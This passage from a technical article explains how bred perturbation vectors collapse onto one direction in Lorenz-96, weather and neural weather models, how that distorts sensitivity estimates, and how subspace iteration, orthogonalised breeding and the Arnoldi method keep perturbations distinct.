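$$\frac{dX_k}{dt}=-X_{k-1}\left(X_{k-2}-X_{k+1}\right)-X_k+F$$

The first term moves energy between sites, the second damps it and the constant $F$ supplies it. With $F=8$ the system is chaotic.

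Pazó and colleagues bred 10 vectors on a ring of 128 sites and averaged the ensemble dimension over time. The vectors were diverse at large amplitudes, but the dimension fell to 1 as the amplitude shrank. With the Euclidean norm the fall was abrupt, so a tester who reduces the amplitude in small steps may get little warning before the vectors align. The fall was more gradual with a norm based on the geometric mean, which can serve as a remedy.

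The collapsed vectors also agreed with one another much better than with the leading Lyapunov vector. With the Euclidean norm, their average angle to the Lyapunov vector was still above 45 degrees when their dimension had reached 1. So agreement between breeding runs does not prove that they have found the direction in which infinitesimal perturbations grow fastest.

Giggins and Gottwald (2020), in *Stochastically Perturbed Bred Vectors*, ran the same equations on rings of 40 and 128 sites. They started 20 bred vectors of size 0.1 from different noise, and after 10,000 cycles the vectors were indistinguishable by eye. Below that size, the vectors lay almost exactly along the leading Lyapunov vector. At larger sizes they began to include other directions, but the ensemble dimension stayed at 1 up to a size of about 8 on the smaller ring and about 5 on the larger.

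*Stochastically Perturbed Bred Vectors in Multi-Scale Systems* (Giggins and Gottwald, 2018), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, used a version with two scales that coupled 12 slow variables to 288 fast ones. The fast variables, which represent convection, fluctuate about ten times faster and are about ten times smaller. In this version, 20 bred vectors collapsed completely only when their size was below 0.7.

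| System | Size up to which D = 1 | As a share of natural variability | Typical error in the starting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scale, 40 sites | about 8 | 35% | 0.10 |
| One scale, 128 sites | about 5 | 12% | 0.18 |
| Two scales, 300 variables | 0.7 | 3.5% | 0.10 |

The third column divides the size by the length of a change that shifts every variable by one standard deviation. In all three systems, perturbations as large as the errors in the starting state collapse. But those errors are unusually small. In the two-scale experiment, Giggins and Gottwald observed every variable at every cycle to create this worst case.

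Agreement between separate runs also depends on long preparation. Nobody breeds perturbations in a weather model for thousands of cycles, and a larger system may need even more cycles. The ring of 40 sites has 13 positive Lyapunov exponents (long-term growth rates), while the ring of 128 has 42. As the ring gets longer, the growth rates fill in a continuous curve, so the gap between the two largest shrinks and separate runs should take longer to agree.

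### Why larger perturbations stay apart

When two bred vectors nearly agree, the small difference between them is itself a perturbation and can grow. Rescaling shrinks this difference by the factor by which the vectors themselves grew, so the vectors merge if the difference grows more slowly than they do and separate if it grows faster.

At a small amplitude, the response is linear. The two vectors grow at the leading rate, say by a factor of 1.5 per cycle. Their difference has almost no component in the leading direction, so it grows at the second rate, say 1.4. After rescaling, the difference is 7% smaller than before, and the vectors merge. At a large amplitude, nonlinear effects slow the vectors' growth, perhaps to a factor of 1.2, but the difference is still too small to be slowed in the same way. If it keeps growing by 1.4, it is 17% larger after rescaling, and the vectors drift apart.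 This explains why collapse can be total below some amplitude and disappear quickly above it.

Giggins and Gottwald note that if the amplitude is too large, the perturbed states resemble random draws from all the states the system can visit. The ensemble is then diverse but has little to do with the present state, and its forecasts get worse. In the two-scale system, the forecast error fell sharply near a perturbation size of 0.7, where the dimension rose above 1. The error rose rapidly again beyond about 5.5, when the slow variables began to dominate the perturbation. Adding and subtracting each vector also becomes less reliable at larger amplitudes, because the opposite of a large growing perturbation may not grow.

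Raising the amplitude also changes what the search measures. The halving test described earlier selects amplitudes at which the response is linear, and at those amplitudes nothing prevents separate searches from converging on one direction. A tester who raises the amplitude until the searches disagree may be measuring perturbations much larger than the errors or alterations of interest.

### Do bred vectors collapse in full weather models?

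Kalnay and colleagues report that in global atmospheric models, bred vectors started from different noise remain distinct, "presumably" because nonlinear terms and parameterizations (simplified formulas for processes such as convection) act as random forcing. In this view, storms too small to matter for next week's forecast keep pushing the larger perturbations in different directions.

In their 1995 manuscript, Toth and Kalnay described running twenty independent breeding cycles in the US weather model, with amplitudes from 1 to 10% of the atmosphere's natural variability. After about three days the cycles had produced very similar patterns, apart from sign and amplitude, but only over roughly half the globe. They concluded that the leading growth rate in those areas must be much larger than the next. Elsewhere several patterns grew about equally fast, and each cycle's recent history, together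 with convection, determined which one appeared.

Their second argument works even where the cycles agree. A global perturbation consists of perhaps 10 to 20 regional patterns in each hemisphere, and each can appear with either sign. The sign of a pattern over North America doesn't determine the sign of one over Australia. If two perturbations contain the same $m$ patterns at equal strength but with random signs, their cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt m$. For 20 to 40 patterns that is 0.22 to 0.16, so the two perturbations are nearly perpendicular even though they contain the same regional patterns.

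This is a reason to measure diversity region by region. Kalnay and colleagues describe a local version of the ensemble dimension, computed from a grid point and its 24 nearest neighbours. Regions where it was low covered about 20% of the atmosphere and typically lasted three to seven days. (They overstate the global diversity in one example, with three regions that each have two possible patterns of either sign. They count 63 independent global patterns, but all of these lie in a space of six dimensions, so the ensemble dimension can't exceed 6.)

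Wang and Bishop, in *A Comparison of Breeding and Ensemble Transform Kalman Filter Ensemble Forecast Schemes*, found little diversity among bred perturbations. They ran CCM3, a global atmospheric model, with a control forecast and 15 bred perturbations through the northern summer of 2000. Nearly all the variance of the 12-hour forecasts lay in a single direction, and three directions had almost none. The ensemble transform Kalman filter, which mixes the perturbations according to what the observations can correct, kept substantial variance in all 15 directions. In smaller ensembles of eight, the errors of different bred forecasts had an average correlation of 0.83 after one day, compared with 0.51 for the Kalman filter method.

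Wang and Bishop rescaled each whole perturbation by a single factor, and they expected the regional factors used at the US forecast centre to prevent such severe collapse. In the journal version (2003), they also tested regional factors and found that both kinds of breeding kept their variance in only a few directions.

The two sides measured different things. Toth and Kalnay classified the patterns in selected regions as the same, opposite or different, and didn't report an ensemble dimension for the whole globe. Wang and Bishop measured variance, which depends on amplitude as well as direction, so their result doesn't mean that the dimension was exactly 1. But their result is still strong evidence that using a realistic model with convection doesn't guarantee a diverse ensemble.

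The Lorenz-96 results suggest that both sides are partly right. Adding fast variables coincided with a drop in the collapse threshold from 12% or more of natural variability to 3.5%, as we would expect if small-scale processes keep perturbations apart. The two versions also differ in other settings, so the comparison is only suggestive. Toth and Kalnay put the errors in real starting states at 5 to 10%, which would be above the lower threshold. But an ensemble can avoid total collapse and still have too little spread. At a size of 1.05, the two-scale ensemble dimension was above 1, but the bred ensemble was still underdispersive at every forecast length.

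### What to expect from neural networks

In any differentiable network, power iteration at a fixed input provably converges to one line from different starting noise if the largest singular value exceeds the second. Convergence is less certain for breeding in a neural weather model, because the control state changes and the amplitude is usually finite. There seem to be no published measurements of the ensemble dimension of bred vectors in such a model, so the argument that they converge depends on how these models respond to small perturbations.

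*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared neural and physics-based models. In the physics-based models, very small perturbations grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, starting at the smallest scales. The neural models were still chaotic, but perturbations in them grew exponentially at a rate that didn't depend on their amplitude, without the burst of small-scale growth.

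The researchers traced this to training data that leave out small or fast processes. They trained networks with the same architecture and training loss on different data from a two-scale Lorenz-96 system, which has 8 slow and 256 fast variables. Networks trained on only the slow variables, sampled every ten solver steps, behaved like the neural weather models. Those trained on every variable at every step reproduced the rapid growth.

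In a linear response, the growth rate doesn't depend on amplitude, and bred vectors merge. Neural weather models also seem to lack much of the small-scale activity that, according to Kalnay and colleagues, keeps bred vectors distinct in physics-based models. It is reasonable to infer that bred vectors merge more readily in neural weather models than in physics-based ones, but this hasn't been measured.

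Separate searches may not converge on one direction, because regional patterns can still take independent signs whatever happens at small scales. Convergence may also be slow. In the Lorenz-96 experiment, the network trained only on slow variables had a leading growth rate about one-eighth that of the true system. If the gap between its first two growth rates shrank as much, separate runs would take about eight times as long to agree. The three breeding rounds in *Huge Ensembles Part I* may be too few to show convergence. The six longer cycles used by Baño-Medina and colleagues would be a better test.

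Pangu-Weather would allow a direct test of whether small-scale growth keeps bred vectors from converging, because its developers released versions with time steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that small perturbations grew slowly in the 24-hour version, whatever their amplitude, but grew rapidly in the 1-hour version and spread from small scales to large ones. The 1-hour version also made useful forecasts for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version. If small-scale growth does prevent convergence, twenty vectors bred with the 1-hour version should have a higher ensemble dimension than twenty bred with the 24-hour version over the same period and at the same amplitude.

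Some newer models add random numbers, but this doesn't necessarily restore the missing growth. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four such models, including Google DeepMind's GenCast and NeuralGCM-ENS, a hybrid of physics and machine learning. At wavelengths of about 400 km, the spread of NeuralGCM-ENS started at less than a tenth of the spread of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and decreased in the first few hours.

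In a model of this kind, the perturbed run and the control run have to use the same random numbers. Otherwise the difference between them includes the effect of the random numbers as well as the perturbation, and bred vectors could look diverse only because each run drew different numbers.

### How to notice collapse

The simplest sign of convergence is a table of cosines with many entries near 1 or −1, which matter equally. If half the members of a large collapsed ensemble point one way and half the other, the signed cosines average close to 0, so the tester should average their absolute values. For weather maps, the tester should also compute the cosines region by region.

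Recording the ensemble dimension in every round is useful because a fall in it shows collapse while it is happening. A high value in the first few rounds means little, because random starting noise vectors are almost perpendicular to each other anyway. The value is trustworthy only once both it and the gain have levelled off.

The tester can also add members and check whether each contributes anything new. This means subtracting from the new unit vector the part that the existing members can reproduce, then measuring the length of what remains. In the two-run example, this remainder is 0.24 after 20 cycles and 0.03 after 40. If it is close to zero for several new members in a row, further searches of the same kind waste computing time, though the ensemble may still contain more than one direction. Kalnay and colleagues report that in a simplified atmospheric model, the local dimension began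 to level off at about 6 bred vectors and had essentially stopped rising by 10 to 15.

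## How lost diversity distorts sensitivity estimates

The members of a collapsed ensemble all lie along one line, so the ensemble samples the network's response only along that line. This is enough to answer some questions about sensitivity but gives wrong answers to others, even if every run was correct.

### What a collapsed ensemble gets wrong

Suppose twenty searches of the toy network with Jacobian diag(10, 9, 1) all end on the first axis, some in the positive direction and some in the negative. Each measures a gain of 10.

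| Quantity | True value | Value from the collapsed ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gain | 10 | 10 |
| Root-mean-square gain over all directions | 7.8 | 10 |
| Total output variance when each input has independent noise of variance 1 | 182 | 100 |
| Perpendicular directions with a gain above 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Largest gain after a repair removes the first direction | 9 | 0 |

The largest gain and its direction are correct, but the other four rows are wrong. A tester who only wants the worst case has lost nothing except computing time.

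The average gain is 28% too high and the output variance is too low because the ensemble contains only the most sensitive direction. Equal noise in all three inputs causes a variance of 100 + 81 + 1 = 182, but the ensemble gives only 100, which is 45% too low. A tester who assumed a typical gain of 10 in all three directions would get 300, which is 65% too high. So a tester can underestimate or overestimate the variance, depending on how they extrapolate from the ensemble.

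The error in the last row is probably the most dangerous. Suppose an engineer adds a filter that removes the first-axis component of every input. If the tester reruns the twenty old perturbations, none of them changes the output, and the repair looks complete. But the largest gain is still 9, in a direction nobody has tried, so the repair has reduced the worst case by only 10%. Testing a repair requires a new search on the repaired network.

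The size of these errors depends on the singular values that the ensemble misses. In the earlier 150,000-input network, with one singular value of 100 and the rest at 0.1, a collapsed ensemble overstates the root-mean-square gain by a factor of about 360 but misses only 13% of the output variance. If the leading singular value is 2 and the rest are 1, the collapsed ensemble overstates the gain by only a factor of 2 but misses more than 99.99% of the variance.

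The spread of a collapsed ensemble depends partly on chance. If all twenty perturbations have the same sign and amplitude, their outputs are identical and the spread is zero. With ten of each sign, the spread in the toy network is 10 times the amplitude, and with fifteen and five it is 8.7 times. Adding and subtracting each perturbation removes this effect of chance. An ensemble that uses only one network can also have too little spread because it leaves out model uncertainty, so a low spread doesn't prove collapse.

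Ordinary breeding also rescales every member to the same amplitude, so the final vectors don't show which grew fastest. *Ensemble Dynamics and Bred Vectors* (Balci, Mazzucato and colleagues, 2018) proposes dividing all members by the same factor, chosen so that the largest returns to the original amplitude. In the toy network, a perturbation along the second axis would then be 59% as large as one along the first after five rounds. The relative sizes stop being informative once the members have collapsed, because the members then all grow at the same rate and their sizes reflect only the starting noise. Recording every member's gain in every round preserves the same information without changing the algorithm.

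### Why twenty matching answers count as about one

Power iteration at a fixed input converges to the leading singular vector from almost any start, so a tester who runs twenty searches from different noise should expect them all to return the same direction. After enough rounds, the runs would agree whether the second singular value was 9 or 0.5, so their agreement doesn't help the tester distinguish between these cases. They would also agree if a mistake in the code, such as a blocked gradient, affected every run.

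Agreement between the searches does show that they have run for long enough. It is more informative in projected gradient ascent with large perturbations, where separate starts could have stopped at different local maxima.

The same problem affects averages. If $N$ estimates have equal variances and every pair has a correlation of $\rho$, averaging them reduces the variance as much as averaging

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

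independent estimates. With twenty estimates and a correlation of 0.99, this effective number is 1.01. By this formula, the eight bred forecasts of Wang and Bishop, with their correlation of 0.83, were worth about 1.2 independent forecasts, and the eight from the Kalman filter method about 1.8.

Giggins and Gottwald saw this effect in their two-scale toy atmosphere. When they plotted forecast error and spread against perturbation size, the curves for ordinary bred vectors were rougher at sizes where the twenty vectors had collapsed. They explain that averaging nearly identical members no longer reduces statistical fluctuations. In one example, the weather could develop in two ways. The collapsed ensemble followed the wrong path as a group, while more diverse ensembles had members on both.

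In short forecasts, this problem can have little effect on the error of the ensemble's average forecast. At the shortest forecast length Giggins and Gottwald tested, the collapsed ensemble's average forecast was only slightly worse than those of the diverse ensembles, probably because none of the averages had moved far from the control forecast. But its continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole range of forecasts with what happened, was already clearly worse.

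### Attributing a change to individual inputs

Testers often want to know which inputs matter most. If they can't backpropagate, they can estimate this by regression, which fits a line to the ensemble members' inputs and outputs. Weather researchers call this ensemble sensitivity analysis, and it goes back to papers by Ancell, Hakim and Torn from 2007 and 2008. Ancell and Coleman (2022), in *New Perspectives on Ensemble Sensitivity Analysis*, define the sensitivity of a forecast quantity $R$ to an input $x_i$ as

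$$s_i=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R,x_i)}{\operatorname{Var}(x_i)}$$

where the covariance and the variance are taken over the ensemble members. This is the slope of a straight-line fit of $R$ against $x_i$.

The slope includes more than the effect of $x_i$ itself. If $g_i$ is the derivative of $R$ with respect to $x_i$, Ancell and Coleman's analysis gives

$$s_i=g_i+\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x_i,x_j)}{\operatorname{Var}(x_i)}\,g_j$$

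so an input with no effect of its own gets a large slope if it varies together with inputs that matter. In one of their examples, the number of places in Florida with heavy storms had a clear slope against the strength of a high-pressure ridge over the western United States 25 hours earlier. They think that changing the ridge alone would probably not affect the storms.

In a collapsed ensemble, all the inputs vary together in fixed proportions. Suppose the output is $3x_1+x_2$ and the tester has two perturbations, (1, 1) and (1, 0.99), which are 0.3 degrees apart. The exact outputs are 4 and 3.99, and solving for the coefficients gives the correct values, 3 and 1. Now suppose a slight nonlinearity raises the second output by 0.02, or half a percent, to 4.01. The output then rises by 0.01 when the second input falls by 0.01, so the estimated second coefficient becomes −1 and the first becomes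 5.

| Method | Coefficients, exact outputs | Coefficients, second output 0.02 too high |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly parallel perturbations, both inputs fitted together | 3 and 1 | 5 and −1 |
| Nearly parallel perturbations, one input at a time | 4.0 and 4.0 | 4.0 and 4.0 |
| Nearly parallel perturbations, ridge regression | 2.0 and 2.0 | 2.0 and 2.0 |
| Separate perturbations (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1.02 |

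Ridge regression adds a penalty on large coefficients (here 0.01 times the sum of their squares). Both ridge regression and fitting one input at a time give stable estimates, but neither recovers 3 and 1. All four methods do predict a change of about 4 if both inputs rise by 1, provided the tester counts the one-at-a-time slope only once. The ensemble provides a good estimate of that combined change but almost no information about how to divide it between the two inputs.

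Statisticians call this problem multicollinearity. A common measure of it, used in *Sparse Identification of Truncation Errors* (2019) and *Regularized Machine Learning for System Identification of Ship Free-Running Manoeuvres* (2026), is the variance inflation factor, $1/(1-R_i^2)$, where $R_i^2$ is the share of input $i$'s variation that the other inputs can reproduce. For two inputs with a correlation of 0.99, the factor is about 50, so the coefficients' standard errors are about seven times as large as with uncorrelated inputs.

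Another measure is the condition number, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix that the regression must invert. *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics* (2025) cites a rule of thumb that values below 100 are harmless and values above 1,000 indicate trouble. For two inputs with equal variance, the condition number reaches 1,000 at a correlation of 0.998. The study's data had a condition number of about $10^{18}$.

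Regressions on many weather variables have the same difficulty. *On methods for assessment of the influence and impact of observations* (2023) describes the joint problem as usually ill-conditioned and recommends Tikhonov regularisation, another name for the ridge penalty. The penalty makes the calculation possible, but it can't supply directions that the ensemble lacks. Heaney, Salinas and colleagues (2018), in *Goal-based sensitivity maps using time windows and ensemble perturbations*, compute a map of sensitivities as

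$$\hat g=M(M^TM)^{-1}d$$

where the columns of $M$ are the members' perturbations and $d$ lists the resulting changes in the chosen output. The map is always a weighted sum of the members. If all the members have the same pattern, $M^TM$ has no inverse, and with a ridge penalty the map is that pattern multiplied by a number. The tester would get the same map for rainfall as for temperature, apart from its strength and sign. Heaney and colleagues warn that members can lose their independence as a model runs, even if they started out independent.

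Fitting one input at a time can be even more misleading. Suppose every member is either (0.995, 0.1) or its negative, and the output is $3x_1$. The second input has no effect on the output, but its fitted slope is about 30, because the output changes by 2.985 whenever that input changes by 0.1. In a fully collapsed ensemble, the inputs that the perturbation changes least get the largest slopes.

Ancell and Coleman also describe a standardised sensitivity, the slope multiplied by the input's standard deviation. Standardising removes the false peak, but in a fully collapsed ensemble it gives a sensitivity of the same size for every input. A significance test doesn't help either. Wile, Hacker and Chilcoat (2015), in *The Potential Utility of High-Resolution Ensemble Sensitivity Analysis for Observation Placement*, keep only slopes whose correlation is significant at the 95% level. In a collapsed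 ensemble with a linear response, every input that varies has a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, so all of their slopes would pass.

Wile and colleagues write that one-at-a-time slopes are perfect when the inputs are perfectly correlated and poor when they are independent. That makes sense if the slopes are used to predict what happens when all the inputs keep moving together. But the slopes give the effect of a single input accurately only when the inputs are uncorrelated, because the extra terms in Ancell and Coleman's formula vanish only then.

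Small ensembles also bias the estimates. Wile and colleagues expect them to overstate sensitivities because they tend to underestimate the variance of the inputs and overestimate the covariance with the output. *Multivariate Ensemble Sensitivity with Localization* (2015) also warns that sampling error can exaggerate the predicted response. In the Salt Lake City fog forecasts that Wile and colleagues studied, 48 members gave roughly the same pattern as the full 96, but the smaller ensembles didn't give accurate values. A collapsed ensemble of 96 may contain far fewer than 48 distinct perturbations, so the number of members isn't enough to judge its sensitivity estimates.

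Regression also can't measure the effect of an input that is the same in every member, because that input has zero variance. *Precursors, Pathways, and State-Dependent Reliability of Long-range ENSO Prediction* (2026) applies the method to El Niño forecasts that all start from the same ocean state and differ only in the atmosphere. The study therefore warns that its slopes describe how differences that arise during the forecast vary with the outcome, not how errors in the starting ocean state would affect that outcome.

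As a remedy, Ancell and Coleman suggest changing the suspected region on its own and rerunning the model. For a differentiable network, the gradient separates the effects of the inputs without regression. Dobra, Pidstrigach and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models*, computed such gradients for cBottle, a network that generates weather maps from sea surface temperatures and the date. Those inputs vary together through the year, but the gradient gives a separate effect for each. Adding up these effects predicted changes in the sunlight reflected from a patch of the North Atlantic with a typical error of 0.76 watts per square metre.

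### When every search agrees on the wrong direction

When searches collapse onto one direction, they still find the largest gain only if that direction is the most sensitive one, which isn't guaranteed. For example, the ten vectors that Pazó and colleagues bred with the Euclidean norm on the 128-site ring matched one another but were on average more than 45 degrees from the leading Lyapunov vector, the direction that infinitesimal perturbations would reach. A random direction in 128 dimensions would typically be about 85 degrees away, so breeding had made progress, but even at 45 degrees only half of a vector's squared length lies along the Lyapunov vector.

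This can happen because the vectors agree if the differences between them die out, whether or not the direction they agree on is accurate. That direction depends on the amplitude, because nonlinear effects change the pattern of a larger perturbation. All ten vectors share a control run and an amplitude, so these effects can shift them all in the same way.

In the test by Pazó and colleagues, vectors bred with the geometric-mean norm were more diverse than those bred with the other norms, but also more accurate, since they were closer to the Lyapunov vector on average. They also grew faster at the same ensemble dimension.

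Even if every run matched the Lyapunov vector exactly, the runs could miss the largest gain. In the earlier two-input network where breeding settles on (1, 0), twenty runs would all give a largest gain of 1, although the true maximum is 10.06. A tester can rely on the largest gain from a collapsed ensemble only if the search was designed to find the maximum, as power iteration is, and has converged.

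### Telling a single sensitive direction from collapse

Some networks do have only one sensitive direction, such as one whose Jacobian is diag(10, 0.5, 0.5). Power iteration gives the same result for this network as for the toy network, with twenty copies of the first axis, a gain of 10 and an ensemble dimension of 1. But in this network, the collapsed ensemble misses only 0.5% of the output variance caused by noise.

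To tell the two apart, the tester searches again in the space perpendicular to the first result:

1. Run the first search until it converges, and keep its direction $v_1$ (a unit vector) and its gain.
2. Start a new search from fresh noise, and remove the component along the first direction: $v\leftarrow v-(v_1^Tv)\,v_1$.
3. Run a round of power iteration and remove that component again. Repeat until the gain and direction settle.
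4. Compare the new gain with the first.

The second gain is 9 for the toy network, so the first ensemble had missed a direction nine-tenths as sensitive as the one it found. For the other network it is 0.5, so that network's sensitivity is concentrated in one direction. Step 3 removes the $v_1$ component in every round because rounding errors keep reintroducing a little of it, which would otherwise grow until it dominated again. There is no universal threshold for the ratio of the two gains. For example, if a gain of 5 is enough to cause damage, a second gain of 6 matters even when the first is 100.

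A few random perturbations in the perpendicular space can't replace the second search, because in a network with many inputs they would probably miss the second direction for the same reason that random noise misses the first.

The first search also has to be accurate. If it stops 7 degrees away from the leading singular vector of diag(10, 0.5, 0.5), the perpendicular space still contains part of the leading direction, and the second search finds a gain of 1.3 instead of 0.5. A second gain larger than the first shows that the first search failed. For example, in the network where breeding settles on (1, 0), the only perpendicular direction is (0, 1), which has a gain of 10.01.

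A tester who has kept the early rounds of two runs can use them to estimate the ratio of the second singular value to the first. In the toy network, with the Jacobian applied once per round, the part of one run perpendicular to the other shrank from 0.24 after 20 rounds to 0.03 after 40. That is a factor of 0.9 per round, which equals the ratio. In diag(10, 0.5, 0.5) the factor would be 0.05, and the runs would agree almost immediately. Power iteration applies the gains twice per round, so the ratio is the square root of the factor. This method works only once the third and later components have faded, so in a large network it is a rough guide and can't replace the second search.

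Random perturbations can still be used to estimate how much of the total response the first direction explains. The mean squared gain over random directions, multiplied by the number of inputs, equals the sum of the squared singular values. This sum is 182 for the toy network, where the first direction accounts for 55% of it, and 100.5 for the other network, where it accounts for 99.5%. For the 150,000-input network with one singular value of 100 and the rest at 0.1, averaging over 100 random perturbations would typically estimate the sum to within about 12%.

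The first direction can be harmful even when its share of the total is small. If the leading singular value is 2 and the other 149,999 are 1, the first direction accounts for less than 0.003% of the total but is twice as sensitive as any direction perpendicular to it.

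## Keeping the perturbations distinct

A tester can find sensitive directions one at a time, searching for each in the space perpendicular to those already found. Finding twenty directions this way takes twenty consecutive searches, and an error in an early search affects all the later ones. Running the searches in parallel and keeping their directions distinct along the way usually works better.

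### Subspace iteration

Subspace iteration is power iteration with several vectors at once. To find $k$ directions at a fixed input:

1. Draw $k$ random vectors, make them perpendicular to each other and give each a length of 1.
2. Multiply each vector by $J^TJ$, which takes one forward derivative pass and one backward pass per vector.
3. Make the results perpendicular again. The first keeps its direction. Subtract from the second its component along the first, subtract from the third its components along the first two, and so on. Then rescale each to length 1. This procedure is called Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation.
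4. Go back to step 2 until the space that the vectors span stops changing.
5. Put the vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$, compute $JV$ and take its singular value decomposition, $JV=U\Sigma W^T$. The columns of $VW$ are the estimated singular vectors, and the diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds their gains.

Without step 3, every vector would turn towards $v_1$. Step 5 saves many rounds, because the vectors often span the right space long before each of them points in the right direction.

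The toy network with Jacobian diag(10, 9, 1) shows how many rounds this can save. Suppose the starting vectors span the same plane as (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1). One multiplication by $J^TJ$ turns these two into (100, 81, 1) and (100, −81, 1), which span the same plane as (100, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). Step 5 then returns these last two directions, with gains of 9.9995 and 9. The first is 0.6 degrees from the leading singular vector. Ordinary power iteration needed about 20 rounds to get that close, because the second component had to fade and did so slowly. Here it doesn't have to fade, since Step 5 returns the second direction separately.

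In general, the error in the estimate of $v_i$ shrinks by a factor of about

$$\left(\frac{\sigma_{k+1}}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

per round. Only the first direction left out of the search, $v_{k+1}$, limits the speed. It therefore helps to carry a few more vectors than needed and discard the extras at the end. If several singular values are equal, their individual directions are arbitrary, but the space they span is not, and subspace iteration finds it.

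To check for convergence, the tester can compute the singular values of the $k\times k$ matrix $V_{\text{old}}^TV_{\text{new}}$. The smallest is the cosine of the largest angle between the old and new spaces, so it should be close to 1.

Each round takes $k$ times as much computation as a round of power iteration, although the passes can run in parallel. For a weather model with 77 million inputs, each vector also takes up about 0.3 gigabytes of memory in Float32, so twenty take up about 6 gigabytes. A single search is usually better for a tester who wants only the leading direction.

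A related procedure applies when the control state changes over time. It skips the backward pass, multiplies the vectors by the Jacobian at each successive state and orthogonalises them as before. Giggins and Gottwald used it to compute the Lyapunov vectors of their toy atmosphere, orthogonalising at each of the 500,000 time steps they allowed for convergence.

### Orthogonalising bred vectors

Breeding can use the same step. After each cycle, the tester collects every member's output difference, makes the differences perpendicular to one another, rescales them to the chosen amplitude and adds each one separately to the next control state. This needs no extra forward runs, but the members are no longer independent, so all of them must finish a cycle before any can start the next.

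Annan studied orthogonal bred vectors in 2004 and compared their growth rates to identify the fastest-growing perturbation. Keller, Hense and colleagues (2010), in *On the Orthogonalization of Bred Vectors*, used a singular value decomposition to orthogonalize the vectors. This treats all ensemble members alike and sorts the resulting patterns by how much of the ensemble's variance they explain, whereas Gram–Schmidt leaves the first member unchanged and alters later ones increasingly. *Initial state perturbations in ensemble forecasting* (2008) also extracts such patterns from bred vectors, in Lorenz's three-variable chaotic model, and compares the modified breeding method with singular vectors.

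It is best to orthogonalise from the first cycle. After 40 cycles in the toy network, two ordinary bred vectors differed by only about 3% of their length. That difference points along the second axis, but restoring it to full amplitude also magnifies any rounding error or nonlinear effect in it about 35 times.

Orthogonalising can also recover a direction that ordinary breeding loses. In the two-input network with Jacobian

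$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1&10\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

breeding settled on (1, 0), with a gain of 1. A second member kept perpendicular to the first has to be (0, 1), which has a gain of 10.01 and lies within 6 degrees of the leading singular vector. But this works so well only because two vectors fill a two-dimensional space. In a large network, a few orthogonal bred vectors can still all miss the most sensitive direction.

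The US forecast centre eventually replaced its independent bred vectors with an "ensemble transform", which Pazó and colleagues describe as a major modification. The transform makes the perturbations perpendicular in a norm based on the inverse of a covariance matrix. If that matrix describes the likely errors in the starting state, the norm measures a perturbation's size relative to those errors.

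This choice of norm affects which perturbations count as distinct. Suppose the typical error is 1 in the first input and 0.1 in the second. The perturbations (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a Euclidean cosine of 0.98, so they look nearly identical. Dividing each component by its typical error gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. The tester should therefore use the same norm for orthogonalising and for computing the ensemble dimension.

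Wang and Bishop's experiments are part of the evidence that the transform helps. Their Kalman filter version kept perturbations much more diverse than ordinary breeding did. Kalnay and colleagues defended using bred vectors unmodified, arguing that the local behaviour of perturbations is what matters because the atmosphere is large compared with a single weather system. Orthogonalising over the whole globe may change little and still leave only one pattern in every region. A tester who cares about one region should orthogonalise the perturbations within it.

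### The Arnoldi method

The Arnoldi method keeps every output difference, whereas orthogonalised breeding discards each one after using it to make the next perturbation. Winkler and Denhard adapted the method from a 1951 algorithm of the same name, which finds the most important directions of a large matrix from its products with a few vectors. A forward run with a small perturbation approximates such a product, so the method needs neither derivatives nor backpropagation.

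With a fixed input $x$ and an amplitude $h$, the steps are:

1. Run the network from $x$ to get the control run, and draw a random unit vector $q_1$.
2. Run the network from $x+hq_j$, starting with $j=1$, and compute $w=[f(x+hq_j)-f(x)]/h$.
3. For each vector $q_i$ found so far, record the dot product $H_{ij}=q_i^Tw$ and subtract $H_{ij}q_i$ from $w$.
4. Record the length of the remainder as $H_{j+1,j}$ and divide the remainder by it. The result is $q_{j+1}$, which is perpendicular to all earlier vectors. Increase $j$ by one and go back to step 2.
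5. After $m$ rounds, take the singular value decomposition of the $m\times m$ matrix $H$. If $c$ is one of its right singular vectors, then $c_1q_1+\dots+c_mq_m$ is an estimated singular vector of the network, and the singular value is its estimated gain.

Column $j$ of $H$ shows how the network transforms $q_j$, expressed in terms of the other $q$ vectors. If $Q$ is the matrix with $q_1,\dots,q_m$ as its columns, then

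$$JQ= QH+\text{residual}$$

for small perturbations. The residual is the part of the response that lies outside the space spanned by the $q$ vectors. $H$ is thus a small model of the network's response within that space.

The two-input network above shows what the method gains by keeping every round. Start from $q_1=(0,1)$. The network returns (10, 0.5), so $H_{11}=0.5$, the remainder is (10, 0) and $q_2=(1,0)$. The network maps $q_2$ to itself. This gives

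$$H=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\10&1\end{pmatrix}$$

whose leading singular value is 10.06. Its right singular vector is approximately (0.995, 0.10), which corresponds to 0.995 times $q_1$ plus 0.10 times $q_2$, or (0.10, 0.995). This is the leading singular vector of the network. Breeding from the same start lost it.

The method can also stop early. If it starts from $q_1=(1,0)$, the network returns (1, 0), so the remainder is zero and there is no $q_2$. Random noise almost never produces exactly such a starting vector, but a converged bred vector may be close to one. Starting again with fresh noise fixes this.

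The gains from $H$ leave out the residual, so for a linear response they never exceed the real gains. Winkler and Denhard also caution that the singular values apply within the small space and can change in the full space. One more forward run per final vector measures its real gain.

The dot products in step 3 have to match the norm. Winkler and Denhard measure perturbations by energy, so they multiply the winds by $\sqrt{1/2}$ and the temperatures by $\sqrt{c_p/(2T_r)}$ before comparing perturbations. After this conversion, a perturbation's Euclidean length is the square root of its energy. They convert back before each forecast.

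They also use a block version, which starts from several random vectors and runs their forecasts in parallel. With a block of eight, each loop adds eight dimensions to the space. The forecasts take most of the computation, and the operations on vectors and matrices take comparatively little.

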